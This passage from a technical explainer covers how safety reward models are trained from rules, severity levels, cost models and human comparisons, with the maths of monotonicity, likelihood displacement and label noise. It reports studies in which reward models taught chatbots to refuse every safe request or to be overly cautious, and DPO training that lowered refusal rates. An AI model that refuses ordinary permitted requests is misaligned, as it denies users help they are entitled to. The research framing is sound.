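The grader's ability matters more. Four graders, from smallest to largest, had mean accuracies of 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% on the 518 replies. Although the smallest grader did worse than chance, the reward built on it ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one in only 5% of comparisons for hard refusals. One likely reason is that the fitted weight can take the opposite sign when a grader is consistently wrong about a proposition, so the grader's answers are still informative. For requests that called for compliance, however, the error rate was 33% with the smallest grader and 1.5%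 with the largest. Models trained with weaker graders therefore refused more safe requests, while their safety hardly changed.

These results are from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones used. OpenAI reported that it had already used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models.

### How human ratings taught a model to refuse everything

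The human-ratings model in the table was a second attempt. The first refused every request in the test set that it should have answered. The annotators had followed their instructions, but the instructions didn't specify how many of the replies to safe requests should be refusals. Only a third of the safe requests came with a low-rated refusal, and the requests that called for refusal came with many high-rated ones, so the data contained three times as many high-rated refusals as low-rated ones.

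The reward model therefore learned that refusals are good without learning when they are bad. It scored refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers, so the model trained against it with reinforcement learning refused everything. The imbalance had this large effect even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. To correct it, Mu and colleagues replaced one reply to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50 and ranked it below the ideal answer. The resulting model no longer refused everything, but it still refused too much.

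The rules avoid such imbalances because the grader scores each reply the chatbot produces during training. If the chatbot refuses a safe request, the reward falls immediately, even if no one included such a refusal in a dataset.

### What the policy's authors decide

The rules need fewer labels because the people who wrote the policy have already fixed the order. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have agreed on a policy, and they treat policy design as outside their scope. Their evaluators were researchers who knew the policy extremely well, so an F1 of 97.1 shows that the chatbot follows the policy but doesn't measure whether users would agree with it.

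The neighbour's letter shows how much the people who write the rules can decide. Earlier examples treated a reply as safer if it offered a lawful alternative, such as mediation. In the example policy of Mu and colleagues, an ideal hard refusal contains only the refusal, so "I can't help with that, but you could try mediation" ranks below "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". There are good reasons for either order. A short refusal avoids lecturing the user, while an alternative may resolve the dispute. With human comparisons, a team could at least notice which reply annotators prefer, but with written rules the team never asks them.

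In return, the developer gets consistency and speed. Annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. Some, for instance, favoured replies with an American suicide hotline number. If the policy changes, human labels may need replacing, whereas a developer can edit a rule and apply it to every reply at once. For example, when Mu and colleagues added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, they raised the resulting chatbot's F1 from 87.7 to 94.2.

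OpenAI acknowledges that moving safety checks from people to a language model reduces human oversight and can amplify that model's biases. It adds that rules are hard to write for subjective tasks such as judging an essay, and suggests combining rules with human feedback. A list of propositions can also be incomplete, like the list of attributes that missed the forged court order.

### Severity levels

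Tiers rank replies to the same request. Safety teams also need to compare harms across requests, which they can do by sorting items into severity levels. If a team sorts 100 letters into five levels of 20, those 100 judgements order 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Only the 950 pairs within the same level remain unordered.

The cumulative ordinal model learns a score from such levels. It gives each item x a risk score s(x) and places thresholds β₁ < β₂ < β₃ < β₄ between the five levels. In its standard form,

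P(level of x is above k) = σ(s(x) − βₖ).

If the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, an item with a score of 1 has a 95% chance of being above level 1, 82% of being above level 2, 62% of being above level 3 and 27% of being above level 4. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the chance of each level. Level 4 is the most likely, at 62% − 27% = 35%.

The formula is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, except that a threshold replaces the second item. A severity label therefore works like four comparisons with fixed reference points. An item at level 4 ranks above the first three thresholds and below the fourth. A developer can also use the thresholds as cutoffs, for instance by blocking everything above level 3.

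In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this model to train safety classifiers for images, requests and replies. To keep the thresholds in order, they learned the first directly and added a positive amount for each later one. They also softened the labels, so that an item at level 4 counts partly as level 3 or 5, and converted the predicted levels into a risk score from 0 to 100. In the example above, the expected level is 3.66, which gives a score of 100 × 2.66/4 ≈ 67.

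Their levels for requests and replies reflect how strongly three existing safety classifiers agree that an item is unsafe, rather than severity in the usual sense. One classifier has three possible verdicts and the other two have two each, which gives 12 combinations. Wang and colleagues grouped these into five levels, from unanimous "safe" to unanimous "unsafe". If all three classifiers flag a crude insult but one misses a veiled death threat, the insult gets the higher level.

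Wang and colleagues had three people compare pairs of items to see whether the levels matched human judgement.

| Difference in level | People found the higher level riskier | Tie | People found the lower level riskier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| All 1,000 pairs | 71.0% | 18.2% | 10.8% |

A developer who turned these levels into strict ordering constraints would contradict people on about one in six pairs from neighbouring levels. Constraining only pairs at least two levels apart would be safer, and in the example with 100 letters it still orders 2,400 pairs.

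Training a classifier on the levels can correct some of their errors. In another test, five people assigned levels to 600 items. The largest classifier trained by Wang and colleagues matched the most common human answer 59.8% of the time, while the original levels, the kind it was trained on, matched it 52.5% of the time. The classifier presumably averages out mistakes that the three judges make on individual items. Small differences in its score still don't reliably predict how people order items. The score matched people's ordering only 34% of the time when two items were less than five points apart, but 97% of the time when they were at least 50 points apart.

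Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, assigned severity more directly. Their benchmark tests whether language models can plan household tasks for robots without causing accidents. It covers 41 hazards, such as wiping a hot stove burner. Two language models rated each hazard from 1 to 10, and their rankings were very similar (a correlation of 0.94). Farag and colleagues averaged the ratings and divided them into low, moderate, high and severe levels.

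They then tested the levels on 30 pairs of hazards, five for each combination of two different levels. Three judges from their organisation decided which hazard in each pair was worse, and the majority agreed with the levels on 28 of the 30 pairs (93.3%). This is encouraging, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be between 78% and 99%. GPT-5.2, another language model, agreed with the levels on 84% of all possible pairs of hazards from different levels. The close agreement between the two original raters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models may share misconceptions about what is dangerous at home.

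### Cost models with a zero point

Researchers can use pairwise comparisons to give harm its own score, called a cost. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes Safe-RLHF, a training method in which one model scores helpfulness and another scores cost. Training then makes replies as helpful as possible while limiting their cost.

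A limit on cost requires a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't provide. The developer can fix this by also asking whether each reply is safe or unsafe. Let h be the more harmful reply in a pair, l the less harmful one and c the cost, and let z be +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The loss is then

−log σ(c(h) − c(l)) − log σ(z_h c(h)) − log σ(z_l c(l)).

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it, as if each reply were also compared with an imaginary borderline reply whose cost is zero.

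Suppose a threatening letter has a cost of 1 and a blunt but lawful one has a cost of 0.2, and annotators call the first unsafe and the second safe. The three loss terms are 0.37 for the order of the pair, 0.31 for the threatening letter's label and 0.80 for the lawful letter's label. The order is already right, but the lawful letter's term is the largest because its cost is positive and a safe response should have a negative cost. Training will mainly push that cost down.

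Safe/unsafe verdicts rank every safe reply above every unsafe one, so annotators only need to compare replies within each group. This works only if the verdicts follow the same standard. If one annotator calls a rude letter unsafe and another calls a ruder one safe, the verdicts rank the ruder letter higher, an order both annotators might reject.

Liang and colleagues compared Safe-RLHF with a simpler rule that prefers the more helpful reply if both are safe, and the more harmless one otherwise. They used each method to train three language models. GPT-4o rated Safe-RLHF more harmless on all three (7.5 to 8.5, compared with 6.3 to 6.5), but a separate tool for detecting harmful text favoured the simpler rule on two of them. On Mistral-7B, GPT-4o also rated Safe-RLHF much less helpful (3.4 compared with 4.9), which fits their concern that Safe-RLHF can make models overly cautious. The comparison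 doesn't isolate the effect of the cost model, because Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning and the simpler rule uses direct preference optimisation.

Developers can set the balance between safety and helpfulness after training. Liang and colleagues train separate versions of a language model to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. Subtracting the weights of the unhelpful version from those of the helpful one gives a direction for helpfulness, and the same calculation gives one for harmlessness. The developer can then add more or less of each direction to the original model without retraining. People still have to compare replies for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

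### Asking people why they chose

A safety-first rule can also be built into the reasons annotators give for their choices. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated racing car from comparisons of short clips and counted driving on the grass as unsafe. The annotator first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it wins automatically. If both are safe, the annotator chooses the better one, for instance because the car covers more of the track.

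The reason for a choice determines how strongly its label counts. The training target is a probability of 1 when a clip wins because the other is unsafe, and 0.75 when it wins for any other reason. Only choices unrelated to safety therefore get softened labels like those discussed earlier. Their score gap settles at about 1.1, while the gap between a safe and an unsafe clip can keep growing. If the model starts out undecided, a safety label also has twice as strong an effect on the scores, because the prediction of 0.5 is twice as far from 1 as from 0.75.

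Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a proof that the reward model puts safety first. The argument shows that safety labels have more influence individually, but it doesn't rule out many other labels outweighing them. The experiment is better evidence. After 500 comparisons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained without reasons. It slowed down on bends and scored lower for covering the track than the best version without reasons. Comparisons with reasons took only slightly longer, at 7.9 seconds each instead of 7.1 to 7.4. Each result comes from ten test drives, and one person provided most of the labels.

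The method also keeps the car safe despite some wrong answers. The car still stayed off the grass when Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but performance collapsed when more than 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. Annotators' time is therefore best spent on getting the answers about unsafe clips right.

Treating every unsafe clip alike also discards information. If both clips are unsafe, the label is a tie, even if one car brushes the grass and the other spins off the track. A more detailed version ranks the reasons a clip is unsafe by severity. In a game with obstacles, the order could be collisions, then potholes, then grass. The most severe reason that applies sets the strength of the label, but someone must again decide the order in advance.

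### Orderings taken from events

In some fields, the order can come from what actually happened. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, trained a model to score the risk of a traffic situation without asking anyone to compare two situations. They took recordings of real driving and constructed pairs from three assumptions:

- In the seconds before a crash or near-crash, a later moment is riskier than an earlier one.
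- Any moment from such a sequence is riskier than a moment from normal driving.
- A situation becomes riskier if one changes a single physical quantity for the worse, for example by shortening the gap between two cars.

The third assumption is attribute monotonicity, applied by adding training pairs. With 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences, the three assumptions gave about 10,000 pairs for each training run. Li and colleagues trained on them with the Bradley–Terry loss, giving more weight to pairs with a larger difference in time or the physical quantity. They also tied the moment of impact to a fixed high score, which anchors the scale much as safe/unsafe verdicts anchor a cost model.

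They tested the scores as a collision warning. When the threshold was low enough to catch at least 90% of dangerous sequences, the model raised a false alarm on an average of 3% of safe ones, compared with 16% for the best existing risk measure. On crashes from a second driving study not used in training, the false alarm rates were 14% and 24%. Warnings in that study came up to 6.0 seconds before impact on average, compared with 2.6 seconds for the best existing measure. Part of this advantage is expected, because the second assumption trains the model to separate dangerous sequences from normal ones, which is also what the test measures, while the existing measures had no such training.

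The pairs based on physical changes were the least useful on their own. On a scale where 1 means no false alarms, a model trained only on them levelled off at about 0.61, compared with 0.91 for order in time and 0.90 for the contrast with normal driving. The physical pairs show that a shorter gap is worse, but not how to weigh a short gap against a high closing speed. Events contain this information because a crash shows which combinations were dangerous. Using several sources together worked better than any one alone.

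The assumptions are sometimes wrong. In one crash, the cars' relative speed fell briefly before rising again, so the risk probably dropped too, even as the impact approached. The first assumption orders those moments incorrectly, but the learned score still fell and then rose again. A strict constraint that risk must rise until impact would have ruled out that drop.

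## Does a new comparison always move the scores the right way?

An annotator who picks one reply over another would expect the chosen reply's score to rise, or at least not to fall. Data monotonicity (as distinct from attribute monotonicity) guarantees that the score never falls. Many preference models in use, including those built on language models, lack this property.

The problem is most serious when labels are few. With 100,000 labels, others on similar replies will probably outweigh one that backfires, but with only 50, that one label may decide which reply comes first. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) also worry that users who see an item drop after they truthfully preferred it may stop answering, ask for their data to be removed, or answer tactically, as some voters do in elections.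 Paid annotators rarely see the scores, so this risk is greater on platforms where users can see how their answers change a ranking.

### How a label can backfire

Fageot and colleagues show the problem with two features and a score that is a weighted sum, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. Item a has the embedding (1, 0) and item b has (2, 0), so a scores β₁ and b scores 2β₁. Suppose both weights start at zero and an annotator prefers a to b. With a step size of 1, the gradient step changes the weights by

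(1 − p)(x_a − x_b) = 0.5 × (−1, 0) = (−0.5, 0).

Item a now scores −0.5 and item b scores −1. The gap has moved the right way, but only because b fell further than a. A third item c, with the embedding (0, 1), still scores 0. It was tied with item a before the label and now ranks above it, although nobody compared c with another item.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the first feature measures. If it counts the threats in a letter, preferring a letter with one threat to a letter with two is evidence that threats are bad, so a letter without threats should move ahead of both. But if the feature measures length, and the annotator rejected the longer letter because it contained an insult, the model penalizes length and the chosen letter loses points even though it contains no insult. A single label isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

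In general, one gradient step changes the score of the chosen item a by

η(1 − p)(x_a·x_a − x_a·x_b),

where x_a·x_b is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching features. The score falls if x_a·x_b is larger than x_a·x_a, which happens when b's embedding points in a similar direction to a's and is sufficiently longer. In the example, the two numbers are 2 and 1. When a model covers only two items and is refitted completely after each label, Fageot and colleagues prove that it is monotone if x_a·x_b exceeds neither x_a·x_a nor x_b·x_b. Two embeddings of equal length always pass this test.

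With more items, a label can move the scores the wrong way even if the pair passes. Suppose four threat-free letters are coded 100, 110, 101 and 111, where the second digit shows whether the letter offers a lawful alternative and the third whether its wording is soft. The score is a weighted sum of these two attributes, and a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights keeps the weights small. Eight annotators have compared 110 with 101 and split four to four, so both weights are zero and all four letters tie. Another annotator then prefers 110 to 111, perhaps because blunt wording is clearer.

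This label lowers the weight of soft wording. The even split also implies that the two attributes are worth about the same, so the weight of the lawful alternative falls too. Refitting gives −0.26 for soft wording and −0.17 for the alternative. The score of the letter the annotator chose therefore drops to −0.17, which is below the score of 100, the letter that has neither attribute and stays at 0. Fageot and colleagues give a similar example with three items, two with one feature each and one with both.

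### Why separate scores never backfire

Giving each item its own score removes the problem, because a label favouring *a* no longer changes a weight that *a* shares with *b*. The label still affects other items through earlier comparisons. For example, if *c* usually beats *a*, raising *a*'s score also raises *c*'s, but by less. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the chosen item's lead over every other item, including the rejected one, never shrinks. This holds for the Bradley–Terry model and generalised versions that accept graded answers such as "slightly better".

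But separate scores are no use for a reward model, because a reply that nobody has compared gets a score of zero. Fageot and colleagues therefore looked for a model that can score new items and still guarantee data monotonicity.

### Embeddings that restore the guarantee

Their model scores each item by a weighted sum of its features, s_a = β·x_a, and chooses the weights β that minimise

‖β‖²/(2σ²) + ½ Σ w_ab (s_a − s_b)² + Σ loss(s_winner − s_loser).

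The first term keeps the weights small. The middle term is a similarity prior, in which the developer sets w_ab higher for pairs of items that should have similar scores. The last term sums the losses on the labels, using the Bradley–Terry loss if the answers are simple choices.

Fageot and colleagues prove that this model is monotone for a class of embeddings that they call diffusion embeddings. The test has three steps:

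1. Make a table of the inner products x_a·x_b, with one row and one column per item.
2. Add a positive number λ to each diagonal entry and invert the resulting matrix.
3. Check that every off-diagonal entry of the inverse is zero or negative, and that each diagonal entry is larger than the rest of its row added together, ignoring signs.

The embedding must pass this test for every positive λ. In the example with (1, 0) and (2, 0), the table's rows are (1, 2) and (2, 4). With λ = 0.5, the inverse has the rows (1.64, −0.73) and (−0.73, 0.55). The second row fails because 0.55 is less than 0.73. Some embeddings that fail the test are still safe, but they are harder to identify.

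An analogy with heat explains why the condition works. Each item is a room, and its score is the room's temperature. The negative entries of the inverse describe walls that conduct heat between rooms, and the surplus on the diagonal describes heat leaking outside. The similarity prior and earlier comparisons add more conducting walls. A new label marking a as preferred to b acts like a heat pump that moves heat from room b to room a.

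Room a could cool only if removing heat from b affected it more than adding the same amount to a. Fageot and colleagues rule this out by following a random walk from room to room until it leaks outside. A walk that starts in b can end in a only if it first reaches a, so it is no more likely to end there than a walk that starts in a. No arrangement of rooms can reproduce the counterexample, in which b's score is always exactly twice a's, because conducting walls only pull temperatures together.

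The simplest diffusion embedding sorts items into categories that don't overlap, such as YouTube videos by channel. An item's score is its category's score plus a correction specific to that item. If the categories are threatening and threat-free letters, a comparison that favours a threat-free letter over a threatening one raises the scores of both the chosen letter and threat-free letters that nobody has compared.

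Overlapping categories can break the guarantee. Fageot and colleagues constructed a case with five items and two ways of categorising them. The guarantee holds when the model uses either categorisation alone, but a label can move the scores the wrong way when it uses both. Letters described by several attributes have the same problem, as the fall in 110's score showed. A developer could instead treat the eight complete profiles as eight categories and use the similarity prior to link profiles that differ in one attribute. Labels on one profile would then still affect the scores of its neighbours, and the guarantee would hold.

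Another option is to keep the shared features but give more weight to each item's own correction. Fageot and colleagues prove that scaling down the shared features enough makes any embedding safe for a given set of comparisons. But the amount of scaling needed depends on which comparisons the model already has, and scaling them down reduces how much the model can infer about new items.

### What the simulations show

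To find out how often embeddings are safe by chance, Fageot and colleagues generated random ones for 2 to 15 items with 1 to 15 features. Safe embeddings were rare when items far outnumbered features, and much more common when there were many features relative to items. Giving each item its own feature also helped considerably. Reward models have far more items than features, since they use a few thousand numbers to describe a practically unlimited range of replies. But their embeddings aren't random, so the simulations don't show how often real labels move scores the wrong way.

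Sharing information across items also reduced the number of comparisons needed to reach a given error. In simulations with 20 items and 10 categories, the model given the categories needed far fewer comparisons than the model with separate scores, averaged over 1,000 datasets. In another simulation, with 25 items and 500 comparisons, a model that combined separate scores with random features had a lower error than models that used either alone.

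These conditions favour the method because a formula generated all the answers, the fitted models assumed the same formula, and the score was a weighted sum of the features given to the best model. The benefit came from sharing information rather than from monotonicity itself, since random features often lack the guarantee. No one has yet shown with human safety labels that enforcing data monotonicity makes a preference model more accurate.

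### What still holds for neural networks

Bareilles and colleagues looked for comparisons that moved scores the wrong way in six Llama language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models by direct preference optimisation on UltraFeedback and compared the scores before and after each gradient step. The chosen reply's score sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and so did the rejected reply's. Scores tended to move the right way more often in models that had not been tuned to follow instructions than in those that had, but the difference was far from consistent.

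They also proved that a weaker guarantee survives, called local pairwise monotonicity. If a trained model receives one more label preferring y to z, the gap between the two scores widens, provided that the label has a small enough weight ε. Approximately,

change in gap = ε(1 − p) gᵀH⁻¹g.

Here g is the direction of parameter change that widens the gap fastest, and H is a matrix describing how strongly the existing labels resist each change. At a strict minimum of the loss, gᵀH⁻¹g is positive for any nonzero g. The existing labels can therefore weaken the new label's effect on the gap but can't reverse it.

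| Model | Gap between the two compared items | Chosen item's own score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate score for each item | Never shrinks | Never falls |
| Weighted sum, non-overlapping categories | Never shrinks | Never falls |
| Weighted sum, arbitrary features | Never shrinks | Can fall |
| Neural network | Widens if the label's weight is small and training has reached a strict minimum | Can fall |

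The theorem's conditions are hard to meet for neural networks. Developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum, and a large network may have many equally good settings instead of one strict minimum. Bareilles and colleagues argue that giving a new comparison a tiny weight is realistic because preference datasets are large. But with only a few dozen labels, each one carries a lot of weight, so the theorem gives the least assurance for small datasets, where a label that moves the scores the wrong way would do the most damage.

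The loss must also keep decreasing as the gap between the scores widens. Softened labels don't satisfy this condition. If the target gap is 2.2 and the model already has a gap of 4, another label for the winner pulls the scores closer together.

A guarantee about the gap protects the order of the two replies the annotator saw. Best-of-n selection needs more, because the chosen reply also has to stay ahead of every other candidate. Bareilles and colleagues give a sufficient condition for protecting individual scores, but it involves a table with a row for every possible reply to a prompt. They consider it highly unlikely that any method for training language models on comparisons satisfies this condition.

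For a single gradient step, the condition is almost the same as in the two-feature example. The chosen reply's score rises if

∇s_y·∇s_y > ∇s_y·∇s_z,

where ∇s_y lists how much y's score responds to each parameter. These responses take the place of the fixed embedding.

### When preferred replies become less likely

In direct preference optimisation, a reply's score depends on how much its probability has changed since training began, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores. Suppose the preferred reply starts at 20% and the rejected one at 10%. If training reduces them to 5% and 0.5%, the preferred reply goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely, so the loss falls. But the preferred reply has lost three-quarters of its probability, and other replies, which nobody has judged, have gained it.

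In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They trained small language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell, on average, from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The two-feature example suggests why: if "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 0), preferring "No" to "Never" lowers the weight on the first feature, negation, which raises the score of "Yes".

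A safety experiment had the same outcome. Razin and colleagues took two chatbots that already refused most unsafe requests and had each write two replies per request. An automated judge marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model chose the better reply when both refused or both complied. Both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. Training on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

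To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues devised the CHES score. Let h⁺ be the sum of the internal embeddings that the language model computes while processing the preferred reply, and h⁻ the same sum for the rejected reply. The score is

h⁺·h⁻ − h⁺·h⁺.

This is the expression from the two-feature example with the sign reversed, so a high score means the preferred reply may lose probability. In tests on UltraFeedback, groups of pairs with higher scores always produced larger drops in that probability. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the drops, so a developer can't judge the risk by how similar two replies look.

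Displacement is not always harmful. Users may not notice it if the probability goes to other good replies. Razin and colleagues point out that direct preference optimisation often improves how well models follow instructions. The danger is greater when few replies are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies found worse performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. Requests that call for refusal are similar, because most alternatives to refusing are harmful.

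### Proposed fixes

Removing troublesome pairs worked best in the refusal experiment. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again. Discarding at least 85% of the labels wastes a lot of work if people provided them. A developer can avoid much of this waste by calculating the score for each answer an annotator could give before asking for one, since the score depends only on the replies and the language model. But some of the excluded pairs may be important, such as two refusals of which only one judges the user.

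Developers can instead add a term to the loss that rewards the model for giving the preferred reply a high probability. This also prevented the fall in refusals, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the probability of preferred replies fell little when training included such a term, but does not test whether it would have fallen more without the term.

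Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the penalty meant to keep the language model close to its original version. They prove that the loss is equally consistent with a penalty that covers only the replies in the dataset. If t is a reply's new probability divided by its original one, the standard penalty on that reply is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some reply outside the dataset is at least as good as those in it, the best solution under the restricted penalty gives every reply in the dataset, including the preferred ones, at most 37% of its original probability.

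Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability hasn't changed. In the loss, this divides each reply's log t by t. If a preferred reply's probability halves, the effective strength of the penalty on it doubles, which counteracts further decline. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts and report less displacement than with the standard loss and competitive benchmark performance. They did not test refusals.

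*ACPO* (2026) found a milder form of the problem in models that process both images and text. Under standard training, the preferred reply's score rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected reply's score fell to −25. If the score has its usual meaning, the preferred reply was still more probable than before training and had lost only part of its earlier gain. The paper's proposed method treats the two replies differently, and it kept the preferred reply's score higher without narrowing the gap between the two scores.

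Preventing displacement doesn't necessarily produce a better language model. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a 2026 study by Li found that none of 20 variants of direct preference optimisation beat the original after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons.

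## Does built-in order hold up when comparisons are noisy?

A correct ordering constraint helps most when labels are few and noisy, because a handful of bad labels can then reverse an order the developer already knows. Noise also makes a wrong constraint harder to notice. How much damage the noise does depends on its cause.

Label noise is any departure of the labels from the judgement that the developer wanted to record. It has at least four causes.

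| Kind of noise | Example with the letters | Effect of collecting more labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips | The annotator clicks the wrong button | The errors average out |
| Errors on close pairs | Two refusals differ slightly in tone | The errors average out, but slowly |
| Inattention | The annotator skims a letter and misses a veiled threat | If most annotators miss it, the labels settle on the wrong order |
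| Answers made up on the spot | The annotator has no view on soft wording and reacts to the phrasing | The errors average out only if the reactions point in different directions |

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for errors on close pairs, since it predicts nearly even votes when two scores are nearly equal. It doesn't allow for the other three. When groups disagree because they have different standards, every label can be accurate, so their disagreement isn't noise.

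### How often do annotators agree about safety?

For *SHARD* (2026), three crowdworkers compared two replies to each of 50 prompts and picked the more harmless one or called a tie. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.48 for helpfulness but apparently no higher than 0.4 for harmlessness. The low value may exaggerate how much people disagreed, because kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer is the same, and the paper's automated judge called almost all the harmlessness comparisons ties. The judge matched the crowdworkers' majority 81.6% of the time on harmlessness.

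Most other recent agreement figures come from people who judged one item at a time, and the figures depend heavily on how hard the items were. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on 93% of requests and replies, with a kappa of 0.66. Harmful replies were rare, though. One annotator marked 161 as harmful and the other only 103, so they disagreed on at least 58 of those 161. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. In *BabelSafe* (2026), annotators could see the relevant safety rule and matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time, but only 72.6% on replies written to fall near the policy's boundary. A language model produced those labels, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes.

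People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) where they had originally called one reply "slightly better" and 74% (34 of 46) for the rest. They were asked which reply they would rather receive, not which was safer, but the result suggests that part of the disagreement between annotators comes from each annotator's own inconsistency.

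### What random flips do

Suppose that a share p of careful annotators would prefer a to b, and that each answer has a probability e of coming out reversed. Votes for a then come from people who prefer a and answer correctly, plus people who prefer b and answer wrongly:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives the recorded lead over an even split, which is (1 − 2e)(p − ½). If e is below one half, the lead keeps its sign and the order stays the same. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information, and above one half, the order is reversed.

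The lead does shrink, however. The number of labels needed to tell a small lead from an even split is proportional to one over the square of the lead, so flips multiply it by

1 / (1 − 2e)².

| Flip rate e | A 90% preference becomes | A 55% preference becomes | Labels needed on close pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 55% | × 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 54% | × 1.6 |
| 25% | 70% | 52.5% | × 4 |
| 40% | 58% | 51% | × 25 |

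If each label has a 25% chance of being flipped, settling 111 against 110 takes about 1,080 labels instead of the roughly 270 needed earlier. The number of labels grows by a larger factor for clear pairs, but the total stays small. For 110 against 010, a majority vote of 21 labels with flips is as reliable as a majority vote of three without them.

Like softened labels, flips shrink the score gaps without changing the ranking. At a flip rate of 25%, the gap for a 90% preference falls from 2.2 to 0.85.

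Repeat agreement gives a rough idea of realistic flip rates. If a person answers the same question twice and each answer is wrong with probability e, the two answers match with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). The 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to e = 20%, which would multiply the labels needed by 2.8. The participants could also say "about the same", so 20% probably overstates the rate of true reversals. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) says that preference datasets may contain over 20% noisy labels.

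Simulations broadly agree with the formula. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise drawn from the Bradley–Terry model reversed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels. The results followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, although the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy.

### What a correct constraint adds, and what a wrong one costs

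A correct constraint is useful to the extent that it prevents mistakes. Suppose five annotators compare 110 with 010, and 90% of careful annotators would choose 110. Without flips, the majority picks 010, the threatening letter, less than 1% of the time, so requiring 110 to score higher changes almost nothing. With a flip rate of 25%, the majority is wrong 16% of the time, and the constraint corrects those errors. With 25 labels at the same flip rate, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time, so the constraint again adds little.

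Now suppose the developer wrongly assumes that soft wording always makes a letter safer. Careful annotators choose the blunt threat, 000, over the softly worded one, 001, 60% of the time. If the assumption is a hard constraint, which the model can never violate, the model cannot score 000 above 001. The closest it can get is to score them equally and predict 50%, which is still wrong by ten percentage points even after a million labels.

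A soft constraint makes violations costly instead of impossible. With the slope penalty described earlier, let g be the score gap in favour of 000 and n the number of labels. If exactly 60% of the labels favour 000, training settles where the pull of the labels balances the penalty:

n(0.6 − σ(g)) = 2λg.

The table shows the predicted preference for 000, whose true value is 60%. The last column includes the typical sampling error of an unconstrained estimate.

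| Labels on this pair | Hard constraint | Penalty with λ = 10 | No constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 51% | 60%, give or take 15 points |
| 100 | 50% | 56% | 60%, give or take 5 points |
| 1,000 | 50% | 59% | 60%, give or take 2 points |

The penalty acts almost like the hard constraint when there are few labels, but the labels outweigh it when there are many. This is also how the flight-choice rules of Geisler and colleagues could reduce the number of labels needed despite being partly wrong.

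With ten labels, the squared error of the predicted probability, averaged over random samples, is about 0.019 with the wrong hard constraint and 0.024 with no constraint. The wrong constraint lowers the error because it keeps the estimate from varying so much from sample to sample. With 100 labels, the error is 0.010 with the constraint and 0.0024 without it. A developer who tests a constraint in a small pilot, and looks only at how well the model predicts probabilities, could therefore conclude that a wrong constraint helps. Random flips make this mistake harder to detect. At a flip rate of 25%, the 60% preference looks like 55%, so exposing the mistake takes four times as many labels.

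Labels can override a soft penalty even when the constraint behind it is correct and the labels are wrong. If annotators keep missing veiled threats, their labels will eventually outweigh a penalty that favours threat-free letters. It therefore seems sensible to use hard constraints only for directions that hold in every case the developer can think of, such as removing a threat, and penalties for plausible but debatable ones, such as soft wording.

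### Monotone networks with noisy answers

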